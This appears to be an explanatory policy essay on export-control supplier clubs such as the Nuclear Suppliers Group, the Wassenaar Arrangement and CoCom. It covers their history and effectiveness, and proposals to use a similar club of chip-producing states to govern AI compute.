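# Supplier clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement as models for AI governance

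## What is a supplier club, and how does it work?

A supplier club is a limited group of states that have a technology and coordinate their controls on its export. Officials call such a group a "multilateral export control regime". Four operate today, covering nuclear goods, missiles, the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms along with the industrial goods that help to make them.

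Several authors have recently proposed a club of this kind for artificial intelligence. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, and firms in a handful of states make those chips and the machines that produce them. They argue that if these states acted together, they could decide who may buy the hardware and on what terms. The states would have leverage because buyers would lose more by refusing the terms than by complying. How well the model applies to AI depends largely on what the existing clubs do. These are mostly standing agreements between national licensing offices to control the same goods and keep one another informed, so they have less power than the word "club" may suggest.

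### Licences and lists

A government keeps a control list of goods, usually defined by technical thresholds, and a firm must obtain an export licence before sending a listed item, or technical knowledge about it, abroad. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's Secretariat, the licensing office considers the destination, the security of its region and the sensitivity of the item. The office also considers the end user (the person or organisation that will finally hold the item) and the end use (what they intend to do with it).

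Those two questions matter because many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A hospital laboratory uses a mass spectrometer to identify compounds in blood, and an enrichment plant can use one to check how far it has enriched its uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore lists mass spectrometers, but only models that can measure ions as heavy as uranium's. The licensing office is concerned about diversion, the movement of a controlled item from its approved buyer or place to an unapproved one.

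Wassenaar's dual-use list has more than 1,000 entries in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, and members revise it every year. No list can cover everything, so since 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also had a "catch-all" provision, under which members require a licence even for an unlisted item if it may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

A control list for AI would start with hardware. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or Blackwell, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI. Chipmaking equipment means the machines that produce chips, chiefly lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older technology, can print fine patterns too, but they need more steps and yield fewer working chips. Buyers of AI chips want compute, the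 computing power used to train and run AI systems, which engineers often count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

Besides buying hardware, people can get access to AI systems through model weights or remote access. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Remote access means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, without owning or importing them. Neither requires shipping goods across a border. The nuclear dual-use rules cover software and technology, but they exempt anything already "in the public domain", and some AI developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

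### The four clubs

| Club | Founded | Subject | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment; nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 | Yes | Yes, since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 43 (42 states and the EU) | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their technology | 35 | Yes | No |
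| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms; dual-use goods and technologies | 42 | Yes | No |

According to Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and the Australia Group in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons in 1984. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist states during the Cold War. Unlike CoCom, which named its targets, all four present clubs formally target no country and will consider an application from any state that accepts their principles.

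None of these clubs has its own treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes its rules through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. In the latest account, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the members describe their Guidelines as not legally binding and commit to applying them through national legislation. Wassenaar's Secretariat uses the phrase "politically binding". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of the club, *Wassenaar Arrangement*, calls it a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. A member that breaks its commitments may have to explain itself at the next meeting, but the others cannot take it to court.

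The clubs are also small organisations. Wassenaar has a small secretariat in Vienna. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan distributes its documents, the United States runs its information-sharing system and Germany hosts its website. The Group does not limit supply or take collective decisions on licence applications. Each government decides under its own law whether to allow a sale, so two members can reach opposite decisions about the same buyer without either breaking a rule.

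### Who gets in, and who decides

Supplier clubs generally expect new members to be suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to consider whether an applicant can supply listed items (or lies on their transit route), follows the Guidelines, has a legally based export control system, complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or an equivalent agreement, and generally supports efforts against weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011) contains its founding text, which the members adopted in 1996 and have amended since. Under its similar criteria, an applicant should produce or export arms or industrial equipment, refer to the Wassenaar lists in its own controls, follow sound non-proliferation policies and run fully effective export controls.

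Both texts present these as factors to weigh, so an applicant that satisfies them all still has no right to join. Existing members must agree, and Casey notes that politics has affected admissions in practice. A state can also follow the rules without joining. Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates have declared that they adhere to the nuclear Guidelines. Such a declaration brings no rights or privileges, and the Group does not verify it.

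The clubs decide by consensus, so any member can block a new admission or a change to the lists and guidelines. Members can also agree to loosen the rules. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to allow nuclear trade with India's inspected civilian plants, although India had never joined the NPT.

The consensus rule causes delay. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that at Wassenaar's December 2024 plenary, members noted that states were acting nationally on quantum computing because the club had found no consensus on it. In October 2023, the Chaudfontaine Group, a think tank of academics, officials and industry representatives, discussed whether to scrap the rule. The European Studies Unit's *A new configuration of strategic trade control regimes?* (2024) summarizes the debate. Supporters argued that majority voting would overcome vetoes, including Russia's, and let the control lists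 keep pace with technology. Opponents replied that states carry out club decisions voluntarily, and that an outvoted member would feel less inclined to do so. They added that seeking majorities might crowd out technical discussion. Abolishing the consensus rule would also require a unanimous vote. Some of the experts ranked the reform among the most desirable options, and others ranked it among the least.

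The second argument seems stronger as long as clubs cannot enforce their decisions. A majority could add an item to the list, but an outvoted state's own officials would still issue its export licences.

### One refused sale

Suppose a laboratory in a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group orders a listed mass spectrometer from a firm in member state A. The firm applies to A's government for a licence. Under the Group's dual-use Guidelines, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), A should obtain two things before approving the licence. The first is a statement from the laboratory of the instrument's uses and location. The second is an explicit assurance that neither the instrument nor any replica of it will be used in a nuclear explosive activity or in a fuel-cycle activity that is not subject to inspection.

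A's officials then consider whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT and accepts inspection of all its nuclear activities, whether the instrument suits the stated use, and whether that use suits the laboratory. A record of clandestine purchases or an earlier refusal would count against the buyer, as would the risk that the instrument might end up in a third country because the buyer's government has weak controls. Suppose the officials find that the laboratory shares an address with a company that once bought centrifuge parts through a front, and so refuse the export.

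A now sends the other members a denial notification, a notice that it has refused this export. The laboratory then turns to a firm in member state B that makes much the same instrument and would like the order. Without the notice, B might approve the sale in good faith, and A's exporter would have lost the business for nothing.

At this point the no-undercut rule applies. At their 1992 Warsaw plenary, the members set up procedures to ensure that once one of them has notified the others that it refused a transfer of a dual-use item, no other member approves a transfer of that item without first consulting it. B must therefore speak to A before granting the licence. B will learn about the shared address, and A can object before the instrument leaves the warehouse.

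The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, describes the policy as one of sharing each denial so that other participants can also deny the request. By the Group's own account, however, B is obliged only to consult, and still makes the decision itself. That duty comes from the 1992 plenary decision. The public Guidelines are weaker, and call only for suppliers to exchange information and consult "as necessary and appropriate".

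Refusing one sale can affect a country's other purchases. In an amendment to its rules for the most sensitive nuclear exports, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012) asked suppliers to show particular restraint towards any state with entities on its territory that are under active denial notifications from more than one member. Refusals by two governments therefore count against the whole country when it seeks, for example, enrichment equipment.

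Wassenaar's rules treat the same case differently. If the item is on the club's Sensitive List or Very Sensitive List, the two annexes for the goods that worry members most, State A must report its refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The suggested contents of the notice include the item, the quantity, the consignee and any agents, the end user, the stated end use and the reason, so B knows whom A turned away. But the Initial Elements says a denial "will not impose an obligation" on other members to deny similar transfers, and B need not consult A. If B approves an "essentially identical" transaction within three years of the refusal, it must notify the other members, but it has up to 60 days after the approval to do so, and the goods may have left by then.

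Even that duty does not apply to the rest of the dual-use list. Members report those refusals in bulk twice a year, and the suggested contents are the destination country, the item, the number of licences and the reason, but not the buyer's name. B could not tell from such a notice that a customer was the one A had turned down. All these notices cover only sales to non-members, so they exclude refusals to sell to Russia, a founding member.

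The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires a member to consult the refusing state before a sale, when this can still change the outcome, while Wassenaar's rule produces a record afterwards. This weaker rule matters for AI because Wassenaar is the existing club closest to AI hardware, with electronics and computers among its nine dual-use categories.

### Between a universal treaty and going it alone

A treaty works differently from a supplier club. Article III.2 of the NPT, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), obliges "each State Party" not to provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless international inspections apply to the material. This obligation is legally binding and covers every party, including the many that have nothing to sell.

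What the treaty lacks is a definition of that equipment. Fifteen supplier states and would-be suppliers supplied one in a series of meetings in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee, which now has 39 members, wrote what became known as the "trigger list", because the export of anything on it triggers inspections by the IAEA. Its understandings "have no status in international law"; governments accepted them by exchanging notes and, in most cases, by writing identical letters to the IAEA's director general. (Casey, like most writers, counts the Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group as one regime, which is how the total comes to four.)

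In the nuclear field, a treaty provides the legal duty, and a club provides the technical detail and keeps it up to date. The Committee amended its list in 2017, 2020 and 2025, even though the conferences that review the NPT ended without an agreed final document in 2015 and 2022. Suppliers have sometimes moved first on policy too. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made inspection of all a country's nuclear activities a condition of supply, and the NPT's parties endorsed the condition three years later. An AI club would start without this kind of support, because no treaty obliges states to withhold AI chips from anyone and no agency inspects data centres as the IAEA inspects reactors.

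At the other extreme, a state can control exports alone. Casey explains that governments seldom like to, because a unilateral control does little to stop a buyer who can find the same good elsewhere, and foreign competitors pick up the trade. Customers who are cut off may also turn to indigenization, the replacement of foreign supplies with home production. The US Department of Defense concluded in 2007 that strict American controls had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build their own space industries, though some analysts dispute this. Nobody has a firm figure for the overall cost. A 2000 Congressional Research Service survey of studies put the immediate losses between 0.007% and 0.2% of American GDP and described the longer-run effects as more uncertain.

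Coordination matters less when an export control has some aim other than keeping a good from a buyer. The United States bans the export by sea of horses for slaughter, and that rule serves its purpose even if another country sells the buyer a horse. Controls on AI hardware, by contrast, are meant to make the buyer go without or accept conditions, so they fail if another country supplies the buyer instead.

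The United States can apply its export controls further abroad than most states can, because its foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. When it added new requirements of this kind in 2022, it exempted countries that adopted substantially similar controls on Russia, which gave its allies a reason to adopt them.

Plurilateral export controls fall between those of a single state and those of a full club. A group of willing states agrees on them outside any club. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and 37 other countries committed to similar export restrictions on Russia and Belarus. That October, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A few months later, the press reported that Japan and the Netherlands, which also make such equipment, had agreed to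 similar restrictions.

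## How much did earlier clubs slow the spread of technology?

An export control can stop a buyer's programme, delay it or make it more expensive. Two clubs have records long enough to help show which happens in practice. CoCom, the Western committee that the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced, lasted from 1949 to 1994, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group has coordinated nuclear exports since the 1970s. There is good evidence that their controls raised costs, some evidence that they caused delay, and very little that they stopped a rich and determined state.

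### CoCom's lists and exceptions

Britain and France, worried by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, proposed the first joint list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. American officials also wanted a list but, according to Casey, preferred to let the Europeans lead because they expected other governments to follow more readily. CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and grew to 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

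CoCom was informal even for a supplier club. In a 1979 chapter called *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted that a written agreement had ever existed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the American embassy. Members kept the committee secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing their share. They never published its lists, so researchers had to work them out by comparing national ones. The secrecy suited European governments, some of which might not have been able to join publicly.

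Members kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, because it contained dual-use items such as jet engines and computers. Members embargoed the most sensitive of these and sold others only up to a fixed quantity. They could sell the rest freely as long as they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

A government that wanted to let a firm sell an embargoed item had to ask CoCom for an exception, and every member had to agree. Each member could therefore veto particular sales by the others, a power that no present club gives its members. The United States used its veto most often and also asked for the most exceptions, and its allies suspected it of trying to reach the customers first. A panel of the US National Academies looked for evidence of this in Europe and Asia and found none, according to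 its 1987 report, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. American firms made many of the computers on the embargo list, so they had more reason to apply for exceptions. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation.

The embargo was widest early on. The scholars Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated that the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 it was down to 118, and in the 1970s it held at about 150. The Americans often wanted to hold back the whole Soviet economy, while the Europeans, who traded more with the East, wanted to restrict only goods with a clear military purpose.

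At first, the United States had strong leverage over Western Europe. In 1949 its aid to the region was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 that trade exceeded the aid. Congress had threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped restricted goods to the East, but no administration ever did. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat had worked or whether officials had avoided a quarrel.

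After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of the allies came to see CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. Mastanduno's history of the committee, *Economic Containment* (1992), argued that without a direct military threat there was "little to sustain Western Europe's interest in the strategic embargo". CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took over its atomic energy list, and the Wassenaar Arrangement took over the munitions list and replaced the industrial list with a narrower one.

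### What the embargo did to the Soviet Union

The National Academies panel made the fullest attempt to find out whether the controls had worked. Its members read classified intelligence and surveyed American exporters, and its consultants examined confidential licence files at the Commerce Department. Much of the best evidence came from a Soviet intelligence officer whom the French code-named Farewell. In 1981 he gave the West internal documents describing what Western technology the Soviet Union was trying to obtain, how it was trying to obtain it, and how well it thought it was succeeding. The panel warned that the officials who wrote the documents may have exaggerated their successes to their superiors.

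The documents describe a Soviet effort with a staff in the tens of thousands, according to *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the panel's chapter on the intelligence. Between 1976 and 1980, the staff fully met more than 3,500 requests from Soviet industrial ministries for particular equipment or documents, about half the total. Around 70% of what they obtained was under some form of Western export control. That share was the same in 1981–85, after Western governments had tightened their rules.

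Those figures suggest that the controls leaked badly, but many of the goods probably arrived late, since the Soviet Union met only about a third of its requests in any single year. Intelligence agencies estimated that it was paying at least twice the market price for dual-use technology bought illegally. In *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the panel concluded that the system, compared with free trade, "inhibits and raises the cost but rarely foils completely" an effort of this size. The panel did not know whether the delays had held up any Soviet weapon.

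One smuggling case shows how much trouble it could take to evade export controls. In 1983 a West German, Richard Mueller, tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, American machines useful for designing microchips. An ordinary Western firm could have ordered them from the manufacturer, but Mueller bought them through front companies in South Africa and West Germany. He reportedly had more than 75 such companies at one point. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment, but some got through.

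Some items matter more than others when a few get through. The panel thought copying a dense microchip was usually a waste of effort, because the manufacturing process is the hard part and the finished chip reveals little about it. American firms themselves needed considerable time to reproduce their own products in foreign factories, even with every detail available. The panel worried more about "keystone equipment", meaning machines that make other goods, such as the precision grinders for ball bearings that the Soviets had bought legally. This distinction applies only partly to AI. A smuggled lithography machine is like the grinders, because it could make many chips if its new owner could keep it running. But a smuggled AI chip is also useful, because the buyer can run it without copying it.

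The panel estimated that the Soviet Union was on average five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. It attributed the gap partly to the Soviet system itself. Secrecy cut laboratories off from one another and from the design bureaus that used their results, and factory managers ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their quotas. The panel also suggested that relying on Western equipment, which was generally outdated, may have preserved or widened the gap. The Soviet Union might therefore have lagged even without the embargo.

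Not everyone agreed that the gap was stable. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet technology for future weapons about five years behind and held that the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in nearly all key fields. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* (1988) describes a Pentagon report that gave a similar warning and urged the West to renew its spending on weapons and research. These judgements concern military technology, whereas the panel was assessing dual-use goods, so both could be right. The 1983 estimate put the Soviets as much as 15 years behind in parts of computing, and computers were among the most common entries on CoCom's embargo list. That could be because the embargo worked where members applied it hardest, or equally because central planning did worst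 in computing, which moved fast and depended on commercial competition.

In 1985 the Defense Department tried to estimate the benefits of export controls in dollars. Its experts reviewed about 2,000 export applications, most of which the government had refused, and picked out 79 that involved militarily important technology. They estimated that approving these would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years, and that the United States and its allies would have had to spend a similar amount on countermeasures. But they did not check whether the Soviets could have bought the same things elsewhere or could have used them. They also assumed that a refused buyer went without, which a study of export controls has to test. The panel asked for the supporting data and did not get it.

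The costs are a little easier to estimate. In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, the panel's consultant, Finan, used licence records and a survey of firms to estimate losses of $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs for 1985. He counted only direct, short-term losses and deliberately kept the figure low. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of the total, and lost sales to the East made up $1.4 billion. He attributed the damage mainly to American rules being stricter than those of the allies, and thought American firms would have suffered little competitive harm if all the members had applied identical controls.

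Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of trade security, disagreed, telling reporters that weaker controls would give the Soviets direct access to American technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). The two sets of figures cannot settle the argument, because the benefits are for 79 refused sales and the costs are for the whole licensing system. However, Finan found that the costs fell mostly on goods of low or medium military importance, where there were many foreign competitors and the security gain was smallest. On that evidence, a shorter control list would have kept most of the benefit at much lower cost.

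### The nuclear suppliers and the Khan network

The Indian test that prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main suppliers began to negotiate common rules for nuclear exports, and this time the Soviet Union took part, because both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Casey writes that the talks were difficult because several Western European suppliers were eager to sell nuclear technology without burdensome conditions.

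The rules from these talks covered goods specially made for nuclear use, but not dual-use goods. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret weapons programme that had bought much of its equipment from foreign firms, including dual-use machine tools. The members adopted their dual-use list the following year.

Nobody has anything comparable to the Farewell file for the countries that have sought nuclear weapons since then. In 1991 a new National Academies panel warned in *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* that its evidence on such countries was limited, partly because so much of it was highly classified. Researchers have had to rely on the history of individual programmes.

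In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, reviewed how some twenty countries developed the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium. He found that many had built centrifuges without significant foreign help. The basic design dates from the mid-twentieth century, and he argued that even some developing countries now have the engineers to reproduce it. In his view, governments cannot rely on export controls to stop such a programme and should give more attention to why states want the bomb.

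However, several governments paid for foreign help, which suggests that building a centrifuge without it was hard. Their supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought parts and materials from European firms, often legally, because the control lists did not yet cover them. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They used trading companies in Dubai and had parts made at a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in early 2004.

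Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were all outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Group's members could have refused every licence application they received and still missed this trade, because the seller was a private network and the goods came from, or passed through, countries with weak controls or none. Denial notifications would not have helped much either, because the network had no need to apply to a member for the finished machines. The suppliers could not close this gap themselves. It began to close in 2004, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states, club members or not, to keep such technology from non-state groups. Casey notes that many non-members now use the clubs' lists for this purpose.

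Khan's customers still needed a long time. Iran received its first centrifuge designs in 1987 and in 2006 announced that it had enriched uranium on a small scale. Controls on high-strength materials and precision parts probably account for some of those 19 years. But Iran also spent part of the period recovering from its war with Iraq, and it later suspended enrichment under an agreement with European governments. We can't observe how fast Iran would have progressed without export controls, so we can't tell how much of the delay they caused.

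Counting cases is also difficult because a government that gives up on a bomb for lack of equipment leaves little trace and looks much like one that never wanted a bomb. Historians who study only the programmes that went ahead will therefore tend to underrate the clubs' effect, while anyone who counts every non-nuclear state as a success will greatly overrate it.

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe asks why only nine states have nuclear weapons when some analysts had expected 25 or more. She attributes the low number to the state of the nuclear market. Competing suppliers relax their conditions to win orders, and buyers play them off against one another. The great powers can restrain this competition, most easily when one of them dominates and with more difficulty when several are bitter rivals. If she is right, supply still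 matters despite Kemp's finding that a capable state can manage alone, because many less capable states would have bought what they could not build. Her argument also implies that a club's success depends on political conditions that its rules cannot create.

### When clubs worked

How well controls worked depended most on the number of producers. In *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, the 1987 panel concluded that controls could not succeed unless the main CoCom members policed their exports, including re-exports to third countries, and the more advanced industrialising countries outside CoCom restricted their own products in the same way. CoCom had trouble with both. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the listed goods and cooperated only informally and somewhat unpredictably. Members were lax about sales to third countries and sometimes failed to stop sales to the Soviet Union itself,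 as when Japanese and Norwegian firms sold it machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. Supercomputers, which were few and expensive, were easier to control. When the United States wanted stricter limits on them in 1984, it needed an arrangement only with Japan, and later with Canada.

The clubs also needed members who feared the same thing. CoCom's list was longest during the Korean War. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet threat was gone, CoCom lasted little more than two years. The nuclear suppliers had no common enemy, but they all feared that more states would get the bomb, which was enough to bring the United States and the Soviet Union into the same group.

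Rapid technical change made the lists hard to maintain. CoCom's members argued for ten years about how powerful a computer had to be before they would deny it to the Soviet military. Because removing an item needed everyone's consent, one government could keep an outdated entry on the list, and the others might respond by not enforcing it. The panel wanted reviews every two years instead of every four. But rapid change also helped the suppliers. The panel doubted that imports could close much of the Soviet gap while the West kept innovating quickly, because smuggled equipment went out of date. When technology changes slowly, officials can enforce the list, but the excluded state also has time to catch up, as Kemp's centrifuges illustrate.

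Controls worked best on goods with few civilian buyers. The panel considered it impractical to control what it called technological commodities, such as personal computers and some memory chips, which firms made and sold in huge numbers. As much as half of the non-military manufactured goods that the United States exported in 1985 needed some form of licence, and one American customs officer abroad complained that his office spent most of its time "chasing after PCs". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, CoCom had a great advantage because the two blocs already traded little with each other, as Stalin had chosen to stay out of the Western economy. Most firms in CoCom's member countries therefore had no customers in the other bloc to lose. AI chips are a poorer fit for such a club, since firms sell them in large numbers to ordinary commercial buyers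 around the world. The machines that print the most advanced chips are more like the supercomputers of 1984, because they are expensive, few in number and made by very few companies.

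## What supplier clubs have been proposed for AI?

People who propose a supplier club for AI want it for one of two reasons. Some want to keep a rival, in practice China, behind the United States and its allies. Others want to make every developer safer by selling chips only to countries that regulate the companies using them. Officials and commentators often mix these aims because both begin with export controls on the same chips. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the American controls. She thought hostility to China was one of the few things people in US policy agreed on, so they could support a measure that hurt China without working out how to judge its success.

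### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a safety scheme for frontier AI, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. Each participating government would require its frontier developers to give notice before any training run above a set amount of compute (10²⁶ FLOP was becoming the usual figure in 2024). Developers would also have to explain how they protect their model weights from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write common standards and check that countries followed them.

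A Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce the standards. Its parties would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A refused country could change its rules and ask the parties to reconsider. The agreement would not cover ordinary chips or small quantities of state-of-the-art ones. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

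Belfield calls this a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, but it would work more like a club, because it would need active help only from the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group's inspection condition of 1992, but the nuclear suppliers could rely on an inspectorate that had existed since 1957, while the AI agency is only a proposal. Belfield thinks the agency's most likely members are American allies, without China.

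Suppliers would have to turn away paying customers. Belfield thinks they go along with the current American controls because they share a concern about China and value their alliance with the United States. He expects that once they impose safety rules on their own developers, they will also not want to sell chips to a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, where competitors could train models without such rules.

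He would build the agreement in four stages. Producers, sellers and large owners of chips would begin by reporting transfers to a registry that tracked each chip from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start. Next, each transfer would be recorded with the chip's holder, so that investigators could hold the last recorded owner responsible if the chip went missing, and auditors would make random checks. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips. One of these would reveal a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message, since a reply from the wrong continent would arrive late. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the last stage. The earlier stages would also help to enforce existing export controls, so governments could begin them without choosing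 between the two aims.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club open to countries that buy chips as well as those that make them. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss them, and coordinate to stop non-members from undermining either effort. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most countries willing to accept all three commitments could join.

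His control list would begin with AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could extend it to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. He expects the arrangement to resemble a new CoCom at first, with formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. A central organisation would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members. Members would also check on one another through peer reviews like those of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the most influential would use their own intelligence services. The others could expel a member that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier hardware and software.

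O'Keefe would require members to restrain their own AI developers, which is more than any existing club asks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's Guidelines, for example, govern what members sell but not the arsenals of those that have nuclear weapons. He admits that his proposal works best if private companies do most frontier development, because a government may be reluctant to regulate its own AI project if it considers the project vital to national security.

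### Limits on everyone's training

Other proposals would stop very large training runs altogether, at least for a time, with no exemption for countries that regulate their developers well. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a Compute Pause Button, which would set a ceiling on training compute and use tamper-proof counters in chips to halt any run that reached it. A global registry and identity checks on buyers would show who held which chips. Governments would also use export controls and production quotas to limit how many chips existed and who could have them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation, in which a code defines what people owe, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors look for evasion.

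The authors chose compute as the trigger because tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed ceiling would soon let dangerous models through. They propose that an expert panel revise the ceiling regularly, perhaps when a model matches an earlier one's results with less compute. They cite the Wassenaar Arrangement and the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes among their inspirations. Wassenaar could contribute a control list, but not the enforcement that a pause would mostly depend on.

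*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips or limiting their use, and concludes that Belfield's plan and the Pause Button both depend on some that are not yet usable. Governments could already use cloud providers' billing records to see who is renting large numbers of chips, but chips that reliably count their own operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had the feature.

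Some proposals would make China a founding member. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training and tracks chips. Its drafters believe developers are not on course to learn how to control a superintelligent system before someone builds one, so a limit that left out either country would not achieve their aim.

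Even a treaty of this kind would treat non-members much as a supplier club does. Under the scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), governments would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility. By default, they would refuse any transfer of chips or chipmaking equipment outside the regime, and in the worst case they could halt production. Commentary on a draft treaty article on the website If Anyone Builds It suggests that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in members' data centres or using members' AI models over the internet.

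### Clubs against a rival

An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, calls on the United States and the other countries that make chipmaking tools to agree on export controls that would deny those tools to China. It cites the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc as a precedent, and warns of economic coercion, Chinese technological dominance and military threats to neighbours such as Taiwan. A club that aims to keep China behind does not need to inspect Chinese laboratories, because nothing China did there would make it eligible to buy the tools.

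The *MATCH Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on chipmaking equipment, has a similar purpose. Its findings describe protecting America's semiconductor advantage as essential to national security and name Chinese companies such as Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. The bill is aimed mainly at allied companies, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China can buy advanced tools from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan, which weakens U.S. export controls and leaves American toolmakers at a disadvantage. The bill's premise is that the United States can bring its allies' controls into line. CSIS considers this politically ambitious and vague about how it would work.

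The closest thing to an existing supplier club for AI is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched on 12 December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI and semiconductors. Digital Policy Alert lists Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries in the first announcement. Ten more countries signed the declaration in June 2026, and The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) put the membership at 24. Pax Pass, a project announced that month, helps partners ship valuable AI goods through Panama but does not restrict supplies to non-members. *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that some EU members want to join for access to chips, while others fear dependence on American technology and new American export controls that could divide the single market.

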